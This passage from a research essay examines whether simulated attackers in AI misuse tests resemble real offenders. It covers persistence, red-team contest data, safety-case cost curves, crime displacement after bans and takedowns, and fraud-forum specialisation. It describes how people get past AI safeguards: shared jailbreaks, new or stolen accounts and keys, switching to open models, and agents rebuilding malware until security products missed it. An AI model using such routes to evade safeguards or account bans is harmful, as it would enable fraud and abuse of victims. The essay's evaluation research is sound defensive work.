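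Including people who aren't attackers could also hide a large difference. Suppose real jailbreaks have a delta of 0.5 for some measure of complexity, but only 10% of the conversations labelled as jailbreaks are real. If the other 90% are no more complex than normal conversations, the overall delta is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, which Creo and colleagues would class as negligible.

A prompt's complexity is also a poor measure of effort. Someone can paste in a long, elaborate prompt in seconds, or spend an afternoon arriving at a short one. Experimenters therefore can't tell from a prompt alone how long a simulated attacker should keep trying.

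### Why contest players aren't offenders

Crucible, the platform of AI security challenges, recorded effort more directly. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 players on 30 challenges. Players used automation in 5.2% of cases, where a case is everything one player did on one challenge. They solved the challenge in 69.5% of automated cases and 47.6% of manual ones.

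The 5.2% is not a share of individual messages. Effort varied widely between players. One player sent nearly 18% of all the messages on the platform, and players made 128 attempts on average, about seven times the median. Players spent a median of 42 minutes on challenges they never solved.

Automation probably accounts for only part of the difference in success, because people who write a program to attack a challenge may be more skilled or determined than people who don't. But a simulation in which every attacker is automated clearly doesn't describe the typical player.

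These players' persistence is not a reliable guide to how long criminals would keep trying. They volunteered for a legal game in which every puzzle was supposed to have a solution, and they risked neither arrest nor the loss of an account they needed. They also didn't have to find victims or launder money. A fraudster might give up sooner than someone who enjoys puzzles, or might keep going longer because they expect to make thousands of dollars.

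### From effort to risk

Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case that shows how a developer could use better evidence about effort. It relies on three curves, which measure different things and come from different people.

The **safeguard evasion cost curve** shows how many harmful requests someone can get answered after spending a given amount of time evading safeguards. Each red team member produces one curve. Graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as an unprotected assistant would give). A separate test estimates how much time someone would lose to account bans, and the developer adds this to the total.

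The **time-cost curve** shows a novice's chance of completing the crime after investing a given amount of time. Experts on the threat estimate this for an unprotected assistant, and the developer uses the red team's results to adjust it. If a novice makes $Q$ useful requests a day and needs an extra $E(r)$ days to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests, then

$$p_{\text{protected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

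The novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but $E(r)$ days later.

The **willingness-to-pay distribution**, $f_T$ in the risk formula, describes how much time different people will spend before they give up. This estimate also comes from experts.

The developer hires contractors with relevant skills, pays them bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest, so that its red-teamers are better at evasion than novices. Red-teamers may also answer the easiest requests first, whereas a novice needs information in the order the project requires. Both differences should make the estimated evasion time too short for novices.

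This caution applies to skill. A simulation that gives every attacker the same large budget makes a separate assumption, that novices are as persistent as the red team. An invented group of 100 would-be misusers shows how much difference this can make. In this group, 60 people will spend 1 hour, 25 will spend 10 hours, 12 will spend 100 and 3 will spend 1,000, but the simulation assumes that everyone persists for 100 hours.

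| Hours needed to get past the safeguards | People who persist | Simulated attackers who persist |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 100 |
| 20 | 15 | 100 |
| 200 | 3 | 0 |

In the simulation, all 100 attackers get past a 20-hour barrier, nearly seven times the 15 real people who would. The simulation also shows no benefit from raising the barrier from 5 hours to 20, even though this would stop another 25 people. Giving every simulated attacker the average persistence of 45 hours wouldn't help, because all 100 would still get past a 20-hour barrier.

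At 200 hours, the simulation errs in the other direction, suggesting that the system is secure when three people would get through. A large budget is therefore cautious only if it exceeds what the most persistent real attackers would spend.

Getting past the safeguards also uses up time that people need for the crime. If the crime itself takes 90 hours, only 15 of the 100 people would have finished it with an unprotected assistant. A 20-hour barrier raises the total to 110 hours, but 12 of those 15 are willing to spend only 100. They get past the safeguards and then run out of time, so only three people finish and the safeguards prevent 12 crimes. The 85 people who gave up at the safeguards would not have finished a 90-hour crime anyway.

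Clymer and colleagues would not count those 85 people, because they define an attempt as more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm. People who will spend only an hour matter more for scams and harassment. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm.

### When to assume that everyone persists

Developers are right to assume that attackers will be very persistent when a single success would be catastrophic. If one crime could kill thousands of people, the three most persistent people in the example matter more than the other 97, and a developer should test the system for at least 1,000 hours. The same applies to government hackers, whose employers pay them to keep trying.

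The simulation's total can also be correct when attackers share what they find. If one of the three publishes a method that anyone can use in ten minutes, all 100 people then need only ten minutes, but only because one person did the work for everyone else.

Sharing a jailbreak doesn't always cause harm immediately. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because each attempt still required a lot of work. A developer who could respond within a month would have time to act. For a crime that takes an hour, there would be almost no delay.

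The same pessimism is wrong when a developer is estimating how many people will commit common, low-value offences or choosing between safeguards that create small obstacles. West Germany's helmet laws would have looked useless if tested on determined motorcycle thieves, who could have brought helmets. A developer who tests only against persistent attackers could likewise discard a safeguard that would have turned away most fraudsters.

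### Handing the work to AI agents

All of this assumes that effort takes people's time, and AI agents are making that less true. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested an agent system called ARTEMIS. One version cost $18.21 an hour to run and another cost $59. The average American penetration tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour for a 40-hour week.

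Clymer and colleagues' novice has less than $30,000. At the lower price, that would buy nearly 1,650 hours of work, more than the most persistent people in the invented group would do themselves. Ten agents running day and night could finish it in about a week. An hour of an agent's work may achieve less than an hour of an expert's, but it requires very little of the offender's attention.

Attackers who use agents should therefore move towards the special case of the work-averse model in which extra work doesn't deter them. Their attacks should also look more like simulated ones, with many variations and no fatigue. Some already do, such as those by the suspected Russian spies, whose agents kept rebuilding malware until security products missed it. Automated red teams use much the same loop.

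*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) considers the objection that attackers will avoid agents because they are unreliable and expensive. It replies that early phishing kits were also unreliable but still made money on a large scale, and that agents can change the economics of an attack by doing only part of the work. The official warnings of autumn 2026 support this reply, at least for attacks on computer networks.

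However, not everyone will use automation just because it is easily available. In 2024 and early 2025, Crucible gave its players sample code for automating their attacks, but they worked entirely by hand in about 95% of cases. Agents have since made automation easier, but beginners on crime forums were still struggling to get useful results in 2026.

A small amount of extra human work can also greatly reduce the number of attackers who get through. Suppose an agent takes over the 20 hours of work needed to get past the safeguards in the invented example. If setting up and supervising the agent takes one hour, all 100 people can get through, as the pessimistic simulation predicted, but if it takes two hours, 60 of them drop out. The agent's 20 hours would also cost $364 at the lower ARTEMIS price, which is a lot for someone prepared to spend only an hour on the crime.

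Agents can make some unprofitable crimes profitable. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that criminals who work on each victim separately need victims of higher than average value. If the work becomes cheaper, less valuable victims become worth attacking. Suppose knowing the name of a victim's dog lets a criminal into one bank account in 10,000, and each account contains $500. Each name is then worth five cents on average. If finding a name takes $2 of human work, the criminal loses money. If an agent can find one for a cent, a million names cost $10,000 and bring in about $50,000.

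Before that $40,000 becomes profit, the criminal has to empty the 100 accounts that the names unlock. At one or two transfers per money mule, this takes 50 to 100 mules. If each mule is good for only one transfer and costs $400, the mules cost $40,000 in total and no profit is left. Herley's argument therefore still partly holds. Agents reduce the cost of researching victims, but a simulation that stops when the attacker gets into the account would leave out the cost of moving the money, which now matters most.

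The case that simulated attackers resemble real ones is strongest for the technical steps of an attack. People still choose the crime, the victims, the software and the budget. Misuse that takes a single request, such as making a sexual image of someone, involves little work to hand over.

Budgets become easier to simulate when attackers use agents, because a person who uses an agent may decide in advance how much money or how many attempts to allow, as an experimenter does. The willingness-to-pay distribution would then need to cover money as well as hours of attention. The simulated attacker would also need software like that of real offenders, who in autumn 2026 often combined attack frameworks with cheap open models. A developer that uses its most capable model and an unlimited budget would be simulating a much better-equipped attacker.

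Delegation may also weaken one of the effects Kireyev measured, because a refusal can discourage only someone who reads it. A person who leaves an agent running overnight may never see the refusals that would have made them stop, but they will probably notice a banned account or a large bill in the morning.

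## Where blocked offenders go next

When a developer bans an account, the user may give up, open another account or switch to a different AI model. The old account's log ends the same way in all three cases, so it can't show how much misuse the ban prevented. Police have the same difficulty when burglaries fall after a street gets better locks, and criminologists have spent decades studying whether such burglaries move elsewhere.

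### Six kinds of displacement

*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, sorts displacement into six kinds. The crime examples in this table come from studies in that review, and the AI examples are invented.

| What changes | Example from crime research | Possible example in AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Offenders move to streets near a police patrol | A seller of fake nude images moves from a forum that bans the trade to a Telegram channel |
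| Time | Offenders wait for a temporary foot patrol to end | A propagandist waits for a developer to relax the extra checks it introduced for an election |
| Target | Burglars turn to businesses after households mark their property | A fraudster who clones voices turns to another bank's customers when the first bank starts screening calls |
| Method | Pirates change tactics when ships are better guarded | A fraudster who gets refusals from one chatbot tries another |
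| Offence | Thefts of vehicles and robberies rise after homes get burglary devices | Someone who can't get working malware asks for scam messages |
| Offender | Port employees begin helping cocaine traffickers after Rotterdam's port tightens security | After police arrest a seller of jailbreaks, a customer takes over the business |

In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, Guerette (2009) calls the last kind "replacement" because the original offender has stopped. Switching to another AI model is a change of method, since the model is a tool for committing the offence.

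Diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, occurs when offending also falls where nobody applied the measure. Guerette explains that offenders may overestimate how far the new risk extends or decide that this sort of crime is no longer worth the trouble. For example, a fraudster who hears that a developer reported a malware writer to the police might stop using the developer's chatbot for phishing, even if the developer had no way to detect phishing.

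Displacement can also leave the public better off. Guerette calls it benign when the new offences are fewer or less serious, such as petty theft in place of robbery, and malign when they are worse. Someone who moves from a leading chatbot to a weaker model on their own computer may do less harm, but no developer can then ban them or warn their victims.

### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. Many of the evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement. Guerette's guide tabulates 572 of these checks, though its text gives the total as 574.

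| What changes | Checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Thirteen studies had enough data to compare how much crime a measure prevented with how much moved nearby. On average, less crime moved than was prevented. This is good evidence against the common belief that preventing crime in one place just pushes it somewhere else.

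The percentages are rough because Guerette and Bowers counted any result "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the studies had weak designs. Nearly half of the checks were for changes in where crime happened, and fewer than one in ten were for changes in how offenders committed it, which matter most when people can switch AI models.

Later reviews mostly agree that crime stopped in one place does not usually move to another. In *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, Telep, Weisburd and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of areas larger than a single crime hot spot and found that displacement was uncommon. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews and also concluded that place-based measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas.

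CREST counts whole studies, so its figures look very different at first. Of 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some sign of it. A study that checks more places has more chances to find displacement. If it makes five independent checks, each with a 26% chance of a positive result, it will find at least one sign 78% of the time.

CREST also reports that 30 of 33 studies found diffusion, and concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That comparison is weak because the two effects were tested in different sets of studies. Researchers may be more likely to test for diffusion when they have already noticed crime falling nearby.

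All these reviews can miss offenders who move far away or switch to a crime that is harder to detect. Guerette gives internet fraud as an example. In local burglary figures, a burglar who switched to it would look the same as one who had stopped offending.

### Why many offenders stop

According to Guerette, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, which alternatives they know, and what opportunities those alternatives offer. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Career criminals and people who steal to pay for drugs have more reason to carry on. After street closures and intensive policing in one part of London, many women gave up street prostitution altogether. Researchers learned that many of them had little commitment to it and had seen it as an easy way to make money.

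Criminologists predict that offenders who continue will tend to stay close to what they know, and will be less likely to take up an alternative the further it is from the original crime. They call this familiarity decay. Guerette warns that researchers have done little to test the prediction.

If blocked offenders tend to switch when the alternative is close and familiar, people who misuse AI should switch models fairly often. Another chatbot may be one browser tab away and works in much the same way, so a person can paste in the same request within a minute. A burglar who moves to a new neighbourhood, by contrast, has to learn its streets and escape routes. The low rates of displacement in studies of streets and housing estates could therefore be a poor guide to what happens when one chatbot starts refusing.

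This argument has a limit, because the most familiar chatbots may refuse the same requests. A casual misuser may stop after two or three refusals, since continuing would mean finding a less restricted tool and perhaps learning how to install it. People's willingness to make that effort would then matter more than the number of alternatives.

### Measuring displacement against the original gain

To decide whether displacement has cancelled a success, researchers need to compare the two. The weighted displacement quotient, which Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised, does this with crime counts from three areas before and after a measure:

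$$\mathrm{WDQ}=\frac{D_a/C_a-D_b/C_b}{R_a/C_a-R_b/C_b}$$

Here $R$ is the number of crimes in the response area, where the measure was in place. $D$ is the number in a nearby area that displaced crime might reach, and $C$ is the number in a similar control area that neither the measure nor displacement should affect. The subscripts $b$ and $a$ mean before and after the measure. Dividing by $C$ adjusts for changes that would have happened anyway.

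Guerette applies the formula to a project in Lancashire, England, that combined policing with better lighting, fencing and youth work. Crimes in the response area fell from 207 to 110. They fell from 178 to 157 nearby and rose from 308 to 318 in the control area, so

$$\mathrm{WDQ}=\frac{157/318-178/308}{110/318-207/308}=\frac{-0.084}{-0.326}\approx0.26$$

The guide prints the answer as 0.411, but its counts give 0.26. This means the nearby area improved about a quarter as much as the response area, relative to the control area. A positive result suggests diffusion. A result between 0 and −1 suggests that displacement cancelled part of the gain, and one below −1 suggests that it outweighed the gain. These interpretations hold only if the intervention reduced crime in the response area.

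Guerette also estimates that the project prevented about 131 crimes, 104 in the response area and 27 nearby, assuming both areas would otherwise have followed the control area's trend.

The quotient doesn't show how much of the change could be chance. If crimes occur independently, a fall from 178 to 157 is well within ordinary variation. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler, 2018) explains that researchers can't calculate a confidence interval for the quotient but can for the alternative it proposes, the weighted displacement difference.

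### Taking down attacks for hire

Online crime is a closer comparison to AI misuse, because customers can change suppliers without leaving home. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. For as little as a few dollars a month, services called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, such as teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

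Police in several countries seized 49 booter domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. For *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues worked with the police to measure the effects. They recorded visits to the seized domains by hosting the page that visitors saw. They also monitored the booters' Telegram channels for new addresses and compared four sets of attack records. Two sets came from decoy machines that look useful to attackers, one from the security company NETSCOUT, and one from the totals that booters publish to attract customers.

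| Attack records | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|
| HOPSCOTCH decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% |
| AMPPOT decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, attacks of the type most common among booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% |

The last column follows from the regression coefficients that Vu and colleagues report. For HOPSCOTCH the coefficient is −0.4991, so attacks ran at $e^{-0.4991}$, or 61%, of the expected level. All four drops were statistically significant but lasted six weeks at most. The second wave had no significant effect on any of the four.

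Even the six weeks may overstate what the police achieved. The first wave of seizures came on 14 December, and attacks often decline around Christmas. At Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, attacks fell significantly in two of the four datasets. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the drop as an upper limit on the effect of the seizures.

### Where the customers went

The seizures did more lasting damage to individual booters than to the market. Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours, but the new domains drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. All 11 booters seized in the second wave returned, and nine of them had already survived the first. The first wave apparently removed the less committed operators. Repeated account bans could follow the same pattern, with the first round removing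 casual misusers and later rounds hitting people who already know how to come back.

About a quarter of the 653,107 IP addresses recorded at the seized domains appeared at more than one of them, so many customers already knew several booters. After a similar takedown in 2018, large surviving booters absorbed much of the lost business. This time the two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves but stayed about the same size, and the recovery came from small new services.

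The data don't show whether individual customers moved from an old booter to a new one. Some people may have stopped while others started, which would also have brought attacks back to their previous level. Vu and colleagues reasonably conclude that cutting the supply is not enough while demand persists.

Some customers didn't react. Months after the first wave, one customer's software was still sending a seized booter hundreds of requests a day for three-hour attacks. The customer was probably a reseller who hadn't noticed. An AI agent that keeps sending requests to a banned account would produce a similar record, which a developer could mistake for the work of a determined human attacker.

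Warnings reduced demand for longer in one earlier case. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran search adverts telling people in the UK who looked for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Legal warnings may still be a cheap safeguard to test on AI misusers, since they would apply to whichever model the misusers tried next.

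### After a deepfake site closed

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for displacement after the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large site for making and sharing sexual deepfakes. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. MrDeepfakes closed about a week later. Its operators blamed the loss of a critical service provider.

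Many members of a Reddit deepfake community had moved to the site after Reddit banned the community, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed activity for 48 weeks on 4chan's board for adult requests and in the deepfake sections of two unnamed sites. To estimate what would have happened without the closure and the new law, they built a synthetic control for each site. This was a weighted combination of activity in other kinds of pornography on the same site that had risen and fallen with deepfake activity before the closure.

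Deepfake activity rose above the estimate on all three sites and stayed there. The measures included new posts and requests, and in some cases new contributors. People leaving MrDeepfakes didn't need to build a new community, because the deepfake sections of the two unnamed sites each had more than 10,000 contributors. An earlier study had counted 1,880 on MrDeepfakes.

This is fairly good evidence that the closure and the law did not suppress sexual deepfakes on these sites, but weaker evidence that people moved there from MrDeepfakes. Activity on one site began rising before either event, perhaps because users expected trouble or for an unrelated reason. A new image generator could also increase deepfakes without increasing other pornography, and the synthetic control would not remove that effect. The net change also depends on how much activity ended when MrDeepfakes closed.

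Deepfake tools, like the people who use them, can move to another site. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified nearly 35,000 deepfake models, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. After Civitai banned such models, about 5,000 reportedly reappeared on another site, Hugging Face, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). Neither site can delete the copies already on people's computers, so a ban mainly affects people who haven't yet downloaded a model.

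### What is known about movement between AI models

Most evidence about people who misuse chatbots and coding agents comes from individual cases, some of which show that attackers can get around an account ban. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's September 2026 report stole AI access keys from several victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Closing an attacker's own account doesn't stop them from using stolen keys, and cancelling a stolen key also cuts off its legitimate owner.

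Other attackers use open models or resold access, according to the British warning of November 2026. Some forum members recommended open models for avoiding the police. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* notes that Telegram groups have also used Grok to make sexual images.

None of this shows how often blocked offenders move elsewhere. An attacker who uses an open model may have switched to it after a ban, or may have chosen it from the start because it was free. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to know what the same person did before and after a safeguard blocked them.

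Each route is hard to count for a different reason. A developer can connect a new account with a banned one if the person reuses a phone number or payment card, but the most careful people won't. Many customers of a reseller may share one account, which makes them look like a single busy user. When someone runs an open model on a private computer, the developer receives no record. Download counts don't measure use, since one person may never run the model while another makes thousands of images with a single copy.

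The developer therefore has the least information about the people who have moved furthest away. If it judges a safeguard by the misuse remaining in its own logs, it will tend to overestimate how much harm the safeguard prevented.

### What a simulation would need

A simulation confined to one model also misses displacement. Its attackers can succeed, fail or run out of attempts, but they can't try elsewhere. If a safeguard reduces their successes from 60 to 20, the simulation shows 40 fewer successes on that model. In terms of the displacement quotient, it measures the response area but not the area where displaced crime would appear.

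A simulation that offers only one model can also make the safeguard look worse than it is. The simulated attacker may spend all its attempts on that model, whereas a person might leave after two refusals.

A simulation of displacement would need several models, including an open one that has no account to ban. It would also need to let attackers open a new account, buy access from a reseller, change the offence or stop. Each choice should require some money, time or knowledge. For example, running an open model might require a powerful computer, while signing up for a second chatbot might require only an email address. Each attacker should know only some of the options, as real offenders do.

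Researchers would also have to measure harm the same way for every model. Counting answers isn't enough, since one model may give a working program and another a broken one. The total harm across models would then show the safeguard's net effect.

Unlike studies of real streets, simulations let researchers run the same attackers with and without the new safeguard while keeping everything else unchanged. They don't need a similar neighbourhood as a control. They should still repeat both runs many times, because the attackers' choices vary by chance.

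The hardest part is estimating how likely blocked offenders are to switch to another company's model. A service that offers several companies' models under a single login could observe some switches. Developers could compare records of banned accounts, if privacy law and their competitive interests allowed it, and researchers could interview offenders. Without such data, the simulated attackers' switching rate would depend on the prompts and costs the experimenters gave them, so the estimated net effect of blocking would depend on guesses.

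### An invented case

Suppose a developer blocks 100 attempts at misuse, each of which would otherwise have caused one unit of harm. Forty of them end there. In 35 cases the person moves to another tool that is half as useful, and in 25 the person returns with a new account and succeeds. The net reduction in harm is

$$100-(40\times0+35\times0.5+25\times1)=57.5$$

The safeguard prevents 57.5 units of harm. A single-model simulation without new accounts would give a figure of 100. One that allowed new accounts would give 75, because it would still miss the people who moved to the other tool. If the developer recognised only ten of the 25 people who came back, it would estimate a reduction of 90 from its own records.

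The calculation assumes that a tool half as useful does half the harm, but for some crimes harm is closer to all or nothing. If the weaker tool can't produce working malware, the 35 people who switch do no harm and the net reduction is 75. If it can still make a convincing fake image, they do as much harm as before and the reduction is only 40. Diffusion would increase the reduction. If news of the bans also discouraged ten similar attempts that the developer would never have detected, the original 57.5 would become 67.5.

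Displacement also changes the value of further safeguards. Suppose the developer adds an identity check that stops 15 of the 25 people from opening new accounts, and all 15 move to the weaker tool. Now 40 attempts end, 50 move and ten return, so the net reduction is

$$100-(50\times0.5+10\times1)=65$$

A single-model simulation would credit the identity check with preventing 15 units of harm, twice the 7.5 it actually prevents.

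## Motives, social ties and the division of labour

A blocked offender can also pay someone else to do the work. If a chatbot won't write malware, a forum seller may already have some for sale, and other sellers offer stolen card numbers, forged passports and help laundering money. Most simulated attackers work alone towards a single goal that an experimenter chose. A persona like this can't represent someone who does only one part of a crime, someone who offends to impress other people, or someone who wasn't thinking of breaking the law when the conversation began.

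### Six stages of fraud

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied how people divide the work of fraud on Dread, a large discussion forum on the dark web. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities, written by 50,761 users between February 2018 and January 2026. They sorted the communities into six stages of fraud, from getting the tools to laundering the money.

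| Stage | Main subject | Users | Mentions of AI | Share of posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 15,025 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen payment cards | 19,720 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 25,638 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 5,426 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Defrauding banks | 2,065 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering money | 3,478 | 5 | 0.04% |

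Most users (71.6%) were active in only one stage. The 8.8% active in three or more stages wrote 48.4% of the content. Only 89 accounts took part in all three later stages and at least one of the earlier ones, so a simulated attacker that handles a whole fraud by itself resembles very few of these people.

The 71.6% figure overstates how specialised users are, because many hardly posted. Excluding the most wide-ranging 8.8% of users, the median user wrote two messages and was active for less than a day. Someone who writes one message can't appear in two stages. Someone who wrote two and chose a stage for each at random, in proportion to how busy each stage was, would still put both in the same stage 32% of the time.

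Sundriyal and colleagues also conclude that the three later stages have separate, highly specialised populations, because they share fewer users than chance would predict. But their calculation of chance seems to ignore the size of the communities. It predicts that execution would share 892 users with extraction and the same number with capability, which has more than four times as many users as extraction. A simple alternative is to multiply the sizes of two stages and divide by the total number of users:

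| Stages | Users in both | Study's prediction | Prediction from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and execution | 298 | 1,602 | 221 |
| Identity and extraction | 481 | 1,606 | 372 |
| Execution and extraction | 259 | 892 | 141 |

On this rougher measure, the later stages share more users than expected. Still, only about one in eight people who discussed defrauding banks also posted about laundering, which is some sign of a division of labour. The rest may have paid someone to launder their money, laundered it themselves without discussing it, or made no money to launder.

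An offender who buys part of a crime from others needs less help from AI. Suppose a fraud has five steps, and a chatbot has an independent 80% chance of helping with each. A simulated attacker that needs help with all five succeeds 33% of the time, while someone who buys two and needs help with only three succeeds 51% of the time. Dividing the work may also make the requests look more innocent, because a person who builds websites for fraudsters doesn't need to mention fraud.

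### What the forum leaves out

AI came up in only 1,102 posts and comments, and 62% of these were in the hacking community. Execution and extraction together had eight mentions of AI, compared with about 52 expected at the forum's average rate. AI was first mentioned in execution in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in extraction in February 2025.

This is good evidence of what people discuss but weak evidence of what they use. Sundriyal and colleagues searched for 32 names and phrases, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake", so they would miss someone who wrote "my bot answers the victims". They also didn't collect private messages, where people may arrange the crimes. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether offenders in the later stages seldom use AI, are adopting it slowly, or keep quiet about it.

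Victims' reports suggest that at least some of the gap exists because offenders don't post about what they do. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2025 of more than 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI, with losses above $893 million. The people responsible may have no reason to post in a community about banks. A developer who copied Dread's mix of AI users into a simulation would therefore get many simulated users who experiment with hacking tools and almost none who use AI on victims.

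### Drifting into crime

Some people come to crime forums without intending to commit crimes. The sociologist David Matza argued that offenders and non-offenders are not two separate kinds of people, and that people drift in and out of crime when the social ties and moral expectations that normally restrain them loosen for a while.

In *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026) analysed a leaked database from the forum nulled.io, covering January 2015 to May 2016. They had GPT-4.1 classify about 121,000 posts that opened discussions. A quarter were about crime, 41% were in a grey area, and most of the others were harmless. They then used a Markov chain to estimate how likely each kind of post was to follow another. Users who became more open about crime usually moved one level at a time, from harmless to grey or from grey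 to criminal.

This fits the idea of drift, but the study measures only what people disclose. Someone who offends from the first day may wait before admitting it. Classification errors can also look like changes in behaviour. GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels on 83% of a sample of 100 posts. At that rate, if errors are independent, it has a 31% chance of mislabelling at least one of two posts by the same person.

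Some people on crime forums remain neither fully law-abiding nor openly criminal. Paquet-Clouston and Vincendon (2025) described the 105 digital workers they studied this way in *Extending drift theory to cybercrime forum participation*. This is plausible because building a website or running a server is much the same work for a shop as for a fraudster. Motives can also change over time. In *Digital Drift and the Evolution of a Large Cybercrime Forum*, Hughes and Hutchings found that both individual users and the forum as a whole moved towards crime for money.

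### Friends, status and boredom

In their study of AI on crime forums, Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers value the social ties and sense of identity as much as the knowledge. A chatbot can explain code, but it can't introduce a beginner to people who will admire their work. A beginner whose chatbot gives them broken code may also get it working with a friend's help, whereas a simulated beginner usually has only the chatbot.

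Status also has practical value. Vu, Hughes and colleagues explain in *Turning Up the Dial* that trust and reputation are central to underground markets because people trade anonymously and can't easily take a dispute to court. One nulled.io user gave away access to hacked accounts and asked for reputation points in return. A simulated attacker rewarded only for harmful output would have no reason to make that trade.

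Boredom can limit crime too. Many cybercrime businesses struggle to grow because administration, dealing with customers and turning stolen goods into cash are dull work. Someone who took up hacking for excitement might quit once it became this tedious. A language model will answer the thousandth customer as readily as the first, so it simulates that person poorly, though it would be useful to them for doing the dull work.

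### When intent is fixed from the first message

Simulated attackers usually have a harmful goal before they write anything, so if one opens with an innocent question, it is a trick. A real person may ask the same question sincerely and form a harmful plan later. For example, a teenager might ask a chatbot how to automate a game, then how to check whether a password works, and only then think of trying a list of stolen passwords.

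This difference affects which safeguards look useful. Suppose 1,000 people are in the grey area and 5% of them start committing crimes each month. If a warning discourages one in five of those 50 people, ten fewer people start each month. A test in which every attacker has already decided to offend would not measure this benefit.

Experimenters could build personas whose goals change during a conversation, or over several weeks of conversations. They would need real chat histories to estimate how often people's goals change in each direction. Forum posts are a poor substitute, because people may ask a chatbot things they would never ask in public.

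### Why models play villains badly

Even a well-written criminal persona depends on how well the model plays it. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how faithfully language models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The heroes included Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*, and the villains included Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king in *Game of Thrones*.

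A judge model looked for behaviour that didn't fit the character and deducted 1 to 5 points for each lapse. The final score was

$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T$$

where $D$ is the total deduction, $D_m$ the largest single deduction, and $T$ the number of times the character spoke. A character who lost 6 points in total, including 3 for the worst lapse, and spoke eight times would score $5-3-0.3+1.2=2.9$.

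The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, so selfishness lowered the models' scores more than the added malice of villains did. Letting models reason before answering didn't help.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but their comparison of models is weak evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they treat as strongly safety-trained, scored 2.56 on villains, about the same as Grok 4's 2.54. Qwen3-Max scored lowest, at 2.33. Heroes described as loyal also lost more points on average than villains described as cruel, so virtues were not always easy to play.

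Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and had five models play them in interviews and in scenes with three characters. All five models played the immoral characters worse in both tests. Whether the character was famous or newly invented made little difference.

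The researchers then compared the model OLMo 3.1 before and after preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. The training raised its score for fidelity to moral characters from 15.9 to 16.7, but lowered its score for immoral ones from 13.4 to 7.0. This is fairly strong evidence that preference training makes portrayals of villains less faithful, at least in this model. But the model's overall scores for immoral characters were already lower before this training, so it isn't the whole explanation.

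The models lost the most accuracy on characters' motives and goals, and little on traits such as extraversion. A simulated fraudster could therefore have a convincing manner but the wrong motives and goals.

Jun and colleagues also found a partial remedy that requires no further training. They run the model with the full profile and with a cleaned-up version that leaves out the immoral parts, then exaggerate the difference:

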